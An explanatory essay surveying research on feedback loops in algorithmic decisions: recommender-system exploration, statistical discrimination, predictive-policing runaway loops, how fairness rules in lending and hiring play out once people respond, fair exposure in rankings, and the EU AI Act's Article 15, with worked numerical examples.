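An employer can interview an unusual applicant, and a video app can put an unfamiliar clip in a feed. But a site that recommends hotels or films has to persuade users to try unfamiliar ones. Each user would rather have the best option known so far, while the benefit of trying something new goes mostly to later users.

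In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) studied how a site can get users to try untested options by choosing what to reveal. One of their examples is the navigation app Waze, whose president said that it sometimes sends a driver along a road because it has no data about that road.

Suppose drivers arrive one at a time and choose between a tunnel and a ring road. Compared with a road that has closed, they expect the tunnel to save between −1 and 5 minutes and the ring road to save between −5 and 5, with every value in each range equally likely. Each route's true saving never changes, so a single trip on that route reveals it. The first driver takes the tunnel, because it saves 2 minutes on average and the ring road saves none.

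If the app publishes the result, the next driver will try the ring road only if the tunnel lost time. Otherwise every later driver takes the tunnel, and in a quarter of those cases the ring road would have been faster.

The app can do better by keeping the result secret and recommending the ring road to the second driver whenever the tunnel saved less than 1 minute. This driver can infer only that the tunnel saved between −1 and 1 minutes, or zero on average. The ring road also saves zero on average, so the driver has no reason to refuse.

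The third driver is easier to persuade. If the app recommends the ring road, the second driver may have found it faster, or the app may want the third driver to test it. The chance of benefiting from an earlier test makes up for the risk of being the tester. The app can therefore have the third driver run the test if the tunnel saved up to 2.5 minutes, the fourth if it saved up to 3.6, the fifth up to 4.5 and the sixth whatever it saved. (These limits follow from the paper's general formula. Its own worked example gives a higher limit for the third driver and finishes with the fourth.)

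Only one driver has to test the ring road, however many come later, so the average loss per driver shrinks towards zero as traffic grows. But drivers have to understand the app's policy and believe the app will follow it. There must also be some chance that the tunnel will turn out worse than the ring road's average, because otherwise no recommendation could persuade anyone to try the ring road.

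### Why over-recommending has to stay limited

In that model, one trip is enough to answer the question, but a site usually needs many people's reactions to judge a film or a song. Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, therefore assume that good news about a product arrives gradually, and faster if more people try it. A site can speed this up by recommending products it doesn't yet know to be good, but only if users still find its recommendations worth following.

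Suppose 40 out of 100 new films are good, and the time spent watching any film costs a user half of what a good film is worth. A bad film is worth nothing, so users will watch only if the chance that a film is good is at least 50%. Nobody would pick one of these films at random. The site's own research identifies eight of the good ones, and it recommends those to everyone. The other 92 include 32 good films, but the site doesn't know which they are. Suppose it recommends each of the 92 to a random share *a* of users, who can't tell these recommendations from the genuine ones. A user then receives 8 + 92*a* recommendations, of which 8 + 32*a* are for good films. At least half have to be good:

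8 + 32*a* ≥ ½ × (8 + 92*a*), so *a* ≤ 2/7, or about 29%

If the site recommended more untested films, users would ignore all its recommendations, including the genuine ones, and the site would learn nothing from those users. At the limit, early users get no net benefit from the site, because their losses on untested films cancel their gains from the eight genuine recommendations.

Later users gain because the site can recommend more of the good films to them. Relative to honest recommendations, each early user loses the value of four good films, and each later user gains the value of about 4.6. Experimenting is therefore worthwhile in this example if there are at least about seven-eighths as many later users as early ones.

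In the full model, the site also has to start by recommending a film to only a few people. On the day of release, users know that the site can have learned little from earlier viewers, so they have little reason to believe a recommendation. As time passes, it becomes more likely that good news has arrived, and the site can credibly recommend the film to more people. If no good news arrives, the film looks steadily worse, and the site should eventually stop recommending it.

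The site's own research starts this process. The music service Pandora, for example, employs musicologists to classify songs. Without such research, or a few fans willing to try anything, nobody would follow the first recommendation and the site would learn nothing from its users.

The site also needs to commit to its policy, because once users trust it, it may be tempted to over-recommend a little more. Che and Hörner suggest that a site can build a reputation for restraint by limiting how many titles it recommends. The method also works less well when everyone can see every recommendation, because if the site recommended a film to only some users, everyone would realise that it had no good news about it. According to Microsoft's *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, the abstract of a talk by Hörner on an earlier version of the paper, full transparency may even be best if the designer can't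 observe users' costs, or if users choose when to get a recommendation.

These models assume a designer who wants what is best for users overall, but a commercial platform may explore too much or too little. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, model platforms that learn a user's tastes by recommending niche content. A monopolist explores according to its own patience, which can harm a less patient user. If the user can switch to a rival, platforms have to account for the user's patience instead. They then explore less, and the remaining exploration always benefits the user.

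### Who pays for the experiment?

*Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, describes the aim of this research as designing systems that benefit people as a group, though some bear more of the burden. For films, the burden is occasionally watching a dull one, and because people use the site repeatedly, they also benefit from recommendations tried on others. In hiring, credit, bail and medicine, the stakes are higher, and the person who takes part in an experiment may never benefit from its results.

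When a firm has a fixed number of interviews, using one to learn about an unfamiliar applicant means not interviewing someone it expects to be better. The bonus for uncertainty helps people with unusual records only because they want interviews. If a tax authority used the same rule to choose whom to audit, people with unusual records would be audited more often, even if they were honest.

A lender that experiments by lending to a risky borrower can lose its money, and the borrower may end up with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record. The lender and future applicants with similar records get most of the benefit from the experiment. Starting with small loans would limit the harm to both sides, although someone who repays $100 won't necessarily repay $10,000.

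In bail decisions, experimenting means releasing people whom judges would otherwise jail. The defendants benefit, but the risk falls on possible victims of crime, who have no say. Refusing to experiment also harms people, because judges who wrongly believe that a certain kind of defendant is dangerous will keep jailing those defendants.

Medical experiments can harm the patient directly. The hospital with the misleading heart-disease model could check it by catheterising a random sample of patients whom the model rated low-risk. Some would have undetected disease, but most would undergo an invasive procedure without benefiting. A safer test on the same patients would give less precise results but be easier to justify.

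Medical research also normally requires informed consent, which conflicts with the methods that work for recommending films and roads. Those methods depend on people not knowing whether a recommendation is based on evidence or is a test. A driver might accept that as a general policy, but a doctor who recommended an operation in this way would be deceiving the patient.

Full disclosure can also prevent learning. Kremer and colleagues describe an Israeli court order that made the government reveal how public hospitals performed in child liver transplants. The figures were far from statistically significant, but most parents decided to go abroad, and such transplants virtually stopped in Israel. The hospitals then had almost no new cases to show whether the parents' fear was justified. Still, it is hard to argue that parents should not have seen the figures.

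An institution can learn something without a new experiment by comparing strict and lenient judges or recruiters. If it needs to know more, it can hold a lottery among borderline cases. This does little harm, because the candidates look almost equally good, and it gives them all the same chance. But the institution learns little about people far below the cut-off, where a mistaken rule can go unnoticed longest and where experiments appear most harmful.

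## Can a selection rule produce the group differences it reports?

Selection can create a real difference between groups by changing what people do, or an apparent one by changing which outcomes are recorded. A firm that rarely interviews theatre graduates may be wrong about them, but a firm can also be right about a group only because employers treat that group badly.

### A low expectation that proves correct

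*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models employers who decide whom to promote to a more demanding job. Workers belong to one of two groups with the same abilities. Before meeting an employer, each worker decides whether to train, for example by working hard at school or learning good work habits. Employers can't see who has trained, only each worker's group and an imperfect test result. They set a standard for each group based on how many of its members they believe are trained.

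Suppose a promotion is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 in both groups. Of trained workers, 40% pass the test and 60% get a borderline result. Of untrained workers, 20% get a borderline result and 80% fail. An employer loses three times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so it wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker is trained before promoting them. It promotes everyone who passes and nobody who fails, but whether it promotes workers with borderline results depends on how many of their group it believes are trained.

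If employers promote borderline workers, training raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth $8,000, so 80% of the group will train. If employers reject borderline workers, training raises the chance from 0% to 40%, which is worth $4,000, so only 40% of the group will train.

| Per 100 workers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number employers believe are trained | 80 | 40 |
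| Do employers promote borderline workers? | Yes | No |
| Number who train | 80 | 40 |
| Trained share of borderline workers | 92% (48 of 52) | 67% (24 of 36) |
| Number promoted | 84 | 16 |

Employers' beliefs about both groups are correct, and their standards maximise profit given who has trained. Yet the groups' positions could just as easily be reversed. In this example, employers promote borderline workers if they believe at least half of the workers' group is trained. If employers start by believing that 55% of group A and 45% of group B are trained, 80% of group A and 40% of group B end up trained.

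Everyone would gain if group B moved to group A's position. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a 2022 survey, notes that in this model both firms and workers are better off when firms correctly expect more people to be skilled. But no employer can bring that about alone, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. An employer that started promoting borderline workers from group B would lose money, because a third of them would be untrained. Exploration would therefore only confirm the employer's belief about group B, although it could correct a firm's mistake about theatre graduates.

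*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) models an employer with limited attention to divide between two groups. The group the employer examines more closely has more reason to train, and the extra training makes that group more worth examining. Under some conditions, this unequal outcome is the most profitable one for the employer, who may therefore not want to change it.

A résumé experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 provides evidence for part of this cycle. They sent employers fictitious résumés with white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Che, Kim and Zhong point out in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) that résumés with white-sounding names drew more callbacks, and that improving the résumé increased callbacks more for those names. In the model, this lower return on qualifications for group B discourages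 its members from training. The experiment can't show whether real applicants respond by training less, because its applicants were fictitious.

### Equal quality, unequal ratings

Che and colleagues show that a difference can also arise when nobody changes their behaviour. They model an online marketplace where sellers have either a good or a bad rating. A seller's true quality changes from time to time, and the rating can become correct again only after a sale. Suppose buyers hire well-rated sellers from group A more often than those from group B. The extra sales in group A expose more of the sellers who no longer deserve their good rating. The proportion of well-rated sellers who really are good is:

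(δ + *r*) / (2δ + *r*)

Here δ (delta) is how often a seller's quality changes and *r* is the rate at which sales correct wrong ratings. Suppose quality changes once a year on average (δ = 1), and a wrong rating lasts about six weeks in group A (*r* = 8) and six months in group B (*r* = 2). At any time, half of all sellers in each group are good, but among well-rated sellers the share is 90% in group A and 75% in group B. Buyers therefore have a reason to keep preferring group A, even though they face more competition for its sellers.

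The rating system treats both groups identically, so an audit of its code would find nothing wrong. It is always possible for buyers to treat the groups equally too, but that outcome can be unstable, in which case a small shift of attention towards one group grows. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020) similarly shows that employers can favour one of two equally skilled groups of job seekers.

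### Patrols that find crime where they look

Police records are especially prone to this problem, because officers discover some crimes only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two districts each day. The officer picks the district at random, with probability equal to its share of recorded incidents. An incident enters the records only if the officer is there to see it.

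Suppose crime is equal and every visit finds one incident. Each district starts with one incident on record. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | District visited | Incidents on record in A | Incidents on record in B | Chance of visiting A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
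| 5 | A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Mathematicians call this process a *Pólya urn*. Someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The proportions eventually settle, but chance determines where. If each district starts with one incident, every final split of patrols is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of them. Chance matters less when the initial record is longer. If each district starts with ten incidents, the probability of such a lopsided split is about 2%.

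If the districts have different crime rates, the urn's proportions no longer settle at random values. Ensign and colleagues proved that if a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B, all the patrols eventually go to B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52% of them to B.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose each district starts with 100 incidents and the process follows its average path. By the time A's record has grown a hundredfold, B gets about 61% of the patrols. For B to get 90%, A's record would have to grow by a factor of more than three billion.

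The process moves faster if the system discards old records, as real systems tend to do. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use that did not depend on arrests. The district with the higher estimate should have received 57% of the patrols if they were allocated in proportion to drug use. When each record had a 1% chance of being discarded each day, that district's share in the simulations moved towards 100% over 1,000 days.

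Their correction is to discard more incidents from the district that officers visit more. Suppose officers spend 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, and find a crime on one day in ten in each. They record 90 incidents in A and ten in B. If the system discards 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's, nine remain from each. This works like inverse propensity weighting, except that it drops records instead of weighting them. The records then come to reflect the true ratio of crime, though in this example the system discards 82 of its 100 incidents.

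Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. Reports are enough to bring patrols back to an even split if crime is equal in both districts, but part of the error remains if it isn't. Suppose the crime rate is 20% in A and 10% in B, and the system gives equal weight to reports and to officers' discoveries. A should get 67% of the patrols but ends up with 73%, because officers still add incidents to the records wherever they patrol. Ensign and colleagues remove the rest of the error by filtering only the discoveries and giving full weight to reports from the district that officers did not visit.

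All of this assumes that reports and discoveries match the true crime rate. If people in one district are less willing to call the police, the correction can't recover the crimes they don't report. The model also assumes that patrols don't prevent crime, although police usually send them to prevent it.

### What happened when police used predictions?

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had spare time. Either an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

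| Arrests of Black, Latino and white people | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| *Whole divisions* | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black | 41% | 41% |
| Latino | 45% | 46% |
| White | 14% | 13% |
| *Inside the boxes* | 169 | 326 |
| Black | 49% | 56% |
| Latino | 40% | 34% |
| White | 12% | 10% |

Neither comparison shows a statistically significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but its boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

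The result for whole divisions is precise, but boxes accounted for only 3% to 6% of arrests, so even a large change inside them would barely affect it. Inside the boxes, the numbers are small, and a rough calculation that compares arrests within each division puts the change in the Black share anywhere between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 13.

The trial also wasn't designed to detect a feedback loop. The algorithm used crimes that were mostly reported by the public, not arrests or drug offences. The kind of map changed at random from day to day, so crimes recorded under one kind could influence later maps of both kinds. A loop that built up over months would therefore produce little difference between the two. Brantingham and colleagues add that they had no data on stops and searches, and could not tell whether arrests were already biased. Two of them had co-written the original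 2015 report on the trial. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, several of that report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold the software.

Newer evidence suggests that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American police force that used PredPol. In November 2019, the force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software predicted, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept producing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without instructions to patrol them.

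Serious property and violent crime fell by about 30% in boxes that officers were told to patrol, although the estimate is imprecise. Since the software used several of these crimes to make its predictions, successful patrols would tend to make it send officers elsewhere. But reports of gunfire, which the software also used, went up, perhaps because officers heard more shots or because residents were more willing to call when police were nearby. Recorded traffic incidents probably rose too. This force's software did not use them, but they could create a runaway feedback loop in a system that did.

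Jabri also found effects on racial disparities. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell in and around the boxes, while arrests of Black people for those crimes did not. Black people made up a disproportionate share of the extra arrests in traffic incidents. The Los Angeles study made a different comparison, which may explain why its result appears to conflict with these findings. It compared two ways of choosing boxes, while Jabri compared boxes that officers were instructed to patrol with boxes they were not. Jabri had no data on where officers went, and some of the racial differences are only marginally significant.

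A field experiment in Pittsburgh had more encouraging results. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, found 25% less serious violent crime in predicted hot spots that received extra patrols, a difference of 24 crimes over a year. They found no evidence that the patrols led to excessive arrests of minorities, but officers were under instructions to engage with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement. Half of the hot spots came from a model designed to detect temporary increases in crime rather than the highest totals, which spread the patrols over more of the city. No place received the extra patrols two weeks in a row, so each place's records always included weeks without them.

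### Five kinds of feedback loop

The training model and the policing model fail in different ways, because a decision can affect later data at several points. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
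|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
| Individual | People's real qualities | Workers don't train because they expect rejection | Historical |
| Feature | What the system records about people | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result being predicted | A high interest rate makes a borrower default | Measurement |
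| Machine-learning model | Which results reach the training data | Police record crimes only where they patrol | Representation |

*Representation bias* means that the data contain too few people or cases of some kind. *Measurement bias* means that a recorded feature or outcome misrepresents one group more than another. *Historical bias* is harder to detect because the data accurately describe a difference that earlier unfair treatment produced, such as Group B's lack of training.

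Pagan and colleagues simulated each feedback loop in a recommender system with two groups of users. In the sampling loop, people left if the system did not recommend a certain item to them, and newcomers tended to join the larger group. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. The individual loop widened an existing difference in interests. The feature loop, however, removed a bias, because new clicks corrected the system's initial underestimate of one group's interest.

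Most attempts to fix such loops also concern recommender systems. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found only 24 studies that tested a remedy over repeated rounds of retraining or on live users. Of these, 22 were about recommender systems, and fewer than half measured fairness.

### Created, enlarged or preserved?

Suppose police records show twice as many incidents in district A as in district B. The districts may have started with equal crime and equal records, until a few lucky early finds sent more patrols to A. The feedback loop would then have *created* the difference. Or crime may be equal, but police had already recorded 20 incidents in A and ten in B because they used to patrol A more. In the urn model, A would then keep getting about two-thirds of the patrols on average, so the loop would have *preserved* the difference.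 Or A may have slightly more crime, and the loop *enlarged* the difference. Or A may have twice as much crime, and the records are right.

The current records look the same in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where police patrol, such as a survey of victims or a period of randomly assigned patrols. If this measure shows equal crime, records from before the system came into use can show whether the recorded gap already existed. If it shows a real gap that is smaller than the recorded one, and the recorded gap has grown while crime rates stayed the same, the loop has probably enlarged it.

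Where a system sends police therefore doesn't tell us which of these histories occurred. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation which found that PredPol's predictions fell disproportionately on Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That disparity matters to the people who live there whatever its cause, but any of these histories could have produced it.

An independent measure would be misleading if the loop works by changing people's behaviour. A perfect test of skills would find that 80% of group A and 40% of group B had trained, which would seem to prove employers right. The only way to learn whether employers caused the gap is to change how they treat group B and see whether more of its members train. Most employers would have to take part, and the change would have to last until new workers had decided whether to train. If group B then caught up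 with group A, the employers' standards had been maintaining the gap. If it caught up only partly, the groups probably also differ in something else, such as the cost of training.

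## What do fairness rules do once people respond to them?

Suppose a bank lends to 80% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. A regulator could require *equal selection rates*, where the bank accepts the same share of each group's applicants, or *equal true-positive rates*, where it accepts the same share of each group's applicants who would repay. A comparable rule for ranked lists is *exposure in proportion to merit*, where an item that is 10% better gets 10% more attention.

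An auditor can use existing data to check whether a bank or website follows fairness rules, with some guesswork about the people it rejected. Whether the rules help anyone in the long run depends on how the new decisions affect people.

### How many loans help a group?

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans change its borrowers' credit scores. In the paper's simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, so a loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher chance, at least 80%, to avoid losing money on average if it gains $100 from a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default.

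As an example, take 100 applicants from group B, in five bands of 20. The bank starts with the safest band and works down.

| Share of group B that gets a loan | Repayment chance of the last 20 accepted | Bank's average gain on each of those 20 loans | Average change in group B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | $50 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | −$25 | +14.3 |
| 60% | 60% | −$100 | +11.3 |
| 80% | 30% | −$250 | −5.3 |
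| 100% | 10% | −$350 | −30.8 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank would lend to 20% of the group. A rule that raised the rate to 40% or 60% would leave the group with higher scores than the 20% rate would, but one that raised it to 80% would leave its scores lower than if nobody had received a loan.

A rule that requires equal selection rates doesn't set the rate, so the bank will pick the one that costs it least. Suppose that 80% of group A's applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 60% chance, and that the bank wants to lend only to the first set. If group B makes up less than a sixth of all applicants, the cheapest way to comply is to lend to 80% of both groups, because turning away good customers from group A would cost more than the bad loans to group B. If group B makes up between a sixth and a third, the bank will choose 60%, and between a third and two-thirds it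 will choose 40%. In this example, the rule does harm only when group B is small.

Equal true-positive rates work better in this example. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, the bank lends to about 79% of group A and 60% of group B, because lending to people who probably won't repay does little to raise a group's true-positive rate. But Liu and colleagues found that either rule can help where the other does harm, and that equal true-positive rates can even make a bank lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit.

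"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" also applied its model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but requiring equal true-positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average because the bank lent less to everyone. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the paper assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points, that defaulting lowers it by 150, and that being rejected does no damage.

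If the bank underestimates how reliably group B repays, it lends too little to begin with, and the fairness rules do harm in fewer cases. A regulator who knows how loans affect scores could also target the scores directly. In the example, lending to 40% of group B raises the group's scores the most and costs the bank $500 per 100 applicants from that group.

### Can lending more widely pay for itself?

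A bank loses very little on an applicant just below its break-even point, and that applicant may become a good customer. Someone with a 79% chance of repaying costs the bank $5 on average. If repaying the first loan raises the chance to 87%, a second loan earns $35 on average. Since 79% of these borrowers repay the first loan, the bank can expect second loans to earn about $28 per original borrower, which more than covers the $5 loss.

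Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, worked out when this argument holds and simulated it on the same credit data. They measured fairness by the worse-off group's rejection rate and judged each cutoff by its results after borrowers' scores had changed. The bank's original cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. In the main scenario, every cutoff from there down to about 580 could be replaced by a lower one that was better for the bank, the applicants or both, and worse for neither. When repayment raised scores by half as much, this was true only down to about 620.

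The result changed when fairness meant *equal* rejection rates. The bank could then comply partly by rejecting more white applicants, who made up 88% of the data. It did best by ignoring fairness.

A bank that measures its success by accuracy can also gain when its loans harm borrowers. In a scenario where scores could only fall, lending to more Black applicants made the bank's later decisions more accurate because many of the new borrowers defaulted, their scores dropped, and the bank could then correctly reject them. The simulations cover only one round of lending, and they let the bank set a separate cutoff for each group, which the law may forbid.

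### Do equal standards or quotas encourage people to train?

In the model of Coate and Loury, employers correctly believed that 80% of group A and 40% of group B had trained, but these beliefs were correct only because employers promoted borderline workers from group A and not from group B. A law that requires one standard for everyone can end this difference. Suppose group B makes up 10% of workers. About 90% of all borderline workers are then trained, above the 75% that employers need, so employers promote them all. Group B now has as much to gain from training as group A, and 80% of its members train.

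A common standard can also reduce training. If group B made up 90% of workers, only 70% of borderline workers would be trained, so employers would stop promoting any of them. Training in group A would then fall to 40%.

A quota works differently. Suppose the law says that employers must promote the same share of both groups, and group B again makes up 10% of workers. Employers already promote 84% of group A, and cutting back there would cost them more than over-promoting in a small group. But only 52% of group B pass or get a borderline result, so employers also have to promote two-thirds of those who fail. An untrained worker from group B now has a 73% chance of promotion. Training is worth only $2,667 to that worker, and the share who train drops from 40% to 27%. The next cohort does worse on the test, so employers promote even more of those who fail, until the market settles here:

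| Under the quota | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 84% | 84% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 80% |
| Value of training to a worker | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Trained | 80% | 20% |

Coate and Loury call this a *patronising equilibrium*. Group B gets far more promotions than before, but half as many of its members train, and employers' low opinion of the group is still correct. If the government lifted the quota, the promotions would disappear.

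The quota would have worked if employers had believed that 80% of group B were trained. They would have met it by applying group A's standard to group B, and their belief would have come true. But in this example, even a belief that 70% were trained would fall to 20%. The bad outcome also depends on group B being small. If it made up more than about 19% of workers, employers would rather meet the quota by promoting fewer people from group A.

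Later researchers have looked for ways to use a quota without making it permanent. In a 2018 model by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen, which Liu and colleagues summarise, the quota requires equal selection rates only in a temporary job market that people pass through first. The permanent market then reaches an equal outcome without a quota.

### Can responses make fairness goals compatible?

Suppose employers apply the common standard while only 40% of group B are trained. They promote every trained worker and 20% of untrained workers in both groups, so the error rates are equal. But they promote 84% of group A and 52% of group B. Of the workers they promote, 95% are trained in group A and 77% in group B. When the share of people who qualify differs between groups, an imperfect test generally can't make all of these figures equal.

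That impossibility result assumes that the difference between the groups is fixed. Once 80% of group B have trained, the two groups match on every figure. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) uses this kind of response to avoid the conflict between common definitions of group fairness.

In the training example, escaping the conflict depends on some favourable assumptions. Both groups have the same training costs, so the gap can close completely. Employers also have to keep applying the common standard while they still lose money on group B's borderline workers. If training cost group B more, part of the gap would remain, and so would the conflict.

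### When gaming is harder for one group

Most employers and colleges have to apply the same cutoff to everyone, even if some people find it easier to raise their scores. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) gives the example of students who can afford test preparation courses.

The earlier lender wanted true scores of at least 60 and offered loans worth $2,000. Faking a point cost half the applicants (group A) $50 and the other half (group B) $100. A cutoff of 80 gave loans to unqualified people in group A, and a cutoff of 100 denied them to qualified people in group B. Hu and colleagues proved that in general, however the designer weighs the two kinds of error, the best rule never wrongly rejects anyone from the group with lower costs or wrongly accepts anyone from the group with higher costs.

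Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, looked at what qualified people have to pay. Their *social burden* is the average cost a qualified person would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they decide it's worth it. If true scores are spread evenly, the lender's cutoffs impose these burdens:

| Cutoff | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
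| 60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 80 | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The gap between the groups can grow when the lender raises its cutoff to guard against gaming, even if raising a score by one point is equally hard for both groups. In the 2003 credit data, Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff leaves them with more points to make up. Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to gain a point rather than measuring it, so the data show the direction of the effect but not its size.

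They also proved that a designer can't be more accurate than the ordinary cutoff without adding to the burden. But in their model, the only useful defence against gaming is to raise the cutoff. The search engine that committed to a lower weight on an easily faked feature made better decisions and also reduced the burden of gaming.

Helping group B with its costs, as a college might by paying for test preparation, can leave people in both groups worse off and nobody in either group better off. Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 80 and then pays half of group B's costs. Everyone now pays $50 a point, so the lender can raise the cutoff to 100 and get every decision right. But someone from group B with a true score of 70, who used to pay $1,000 to reach 80, now pays $1,500 to reach 100. Someone with a true score of 80 used to pay nothing and now pays $1,000. Group A pays more too, and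 its unqualified members lose their loans.

Hu and colleagues found the same thing in an example where the designer chooses the cutoff and the subsidy together. The designer pays 44% of group B's costs and raises the cutoff from about 40 to 55 out of 100. Wrong decisions fall from 6.4% of applicants to 2.4%, but they are now all rejections of qualified people from group B who used to be accepted. Subsidies don't always backfire, and a designer can prevent this by not raising the cutoff in response to them.

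Unequal resources matter even more when places are limited. Suppose half the applicants to the college with 20 places for every 100 applicants went to poor schools, which halves their scores for the same skill and effort. If the college admits the top 20, it takes 40% of the applicants from good schools and none from poor schools. If it fills the places by lottery among the top 40, it takes 30% of the applicants from good schools and 10% of those from poor schools. Liu, Garg and Borgs found more generally that admission rules which suit the college better tend to give disadvantaged applicants less access.

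### Sharing attention in a ranking

A ranking can turn a small difference in merit into a large difference in attention. Suppose a recruitment site lists two candidates, one who would suit 50% of employers and one who would suit 45%. Every employer looks at the first profile, and half of them also look at the second. If the site always puts the better candidate first, that candidate gets twice as many views as the other, despite being only 11% more likely to suit an employer.

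To give exposure in proportion to merit, the site has to split the 150 views into 79 and 71. No fixed order does this, but the site can put the better candidate first in a random 58% of searches. Employers then see 71.4 suitable profiles per 100 searches instead of 72.5, a loss of about 1.5%. For two candidates and these viewing habits, the loss never exceeds 3%. If one candidate is more than twice as good as the other, exact proportionality is impossible, because the better candidate gets too few views even when always ranked first.

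*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) presents efficient algorithms for this problem on longer lists. The algorithms find the rankings most useful to users among those that meet a chosen rule about exposure for groups or single items.

Such a rule depends on an accurate measure of merit. If the site always listed the better candidate first and measured merit by raw clicks, the first candidate would get 50 clicks and the second about 22. The first would seem more than twice as good, and an auditor would conclude that the second was getting slightly too much attention. Random ordering helps here too, because it lets the site correct the click counts for the effect of position.

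Sharing exposure also reduces what candidates gain by moving up. If the second candidate raises their apparent suitability from 45% to 51%, their views double from 50 to 100 in a strict ranking but rise only from 71 to 76 with proportional exposure. The smaller gain gives the candidate less reason to pad their profile, but also less reason to learn something new.

### What does European law require?

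Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions. If such a system continues to learn after its release, its developer must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

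The original text set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, partly because the technical standards that would spell out the requirements were late.

The clause doesn't define a biased output or specify how much reduction is enough. A model that updates itself every night clearly continues to learn, but it's less clear whether the clause covers a model that a bank refits by hand once a year. A rule that never changes seems to fall outside the clause, even though a fixed cutoff can lower a group's credit scores or discourage its members from training. An employer who correctly predicts that only 40% of group B are trained could argue that the prediction isn't biased, even though the employer's own standard keeps the figure that low.

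Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez point out that selective labels can make an assessment of accuracy wrong, because it may cover only the people a system accepted.

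## How can a system that learns from data it causes be tested?

Comparing two rules on past data can lead an analyst to pick the wrong one, because each rule would produce its own data once in use. Regulators and firms usually start with this kind of comparison. The analyst runs the current rule and a proposed one on the same records and recommends whichever predicts better.

### When past data favour the wrong rule

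Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that two environments can have identical histories and still give the same forecaster different errors once people act on the forecasts. The proof needs only a one-step linear model of a market:

next price change = μ(*H*) + β*A* + noise

*H* is the market's history, and μ(*H*) is the best prediction from it. *A* is the amount that funds buy because of the forecast, and β is how much each unit of buying adds to the next price change. When nobody trades on the forecast, *A* is zero, so β does not affect the data.

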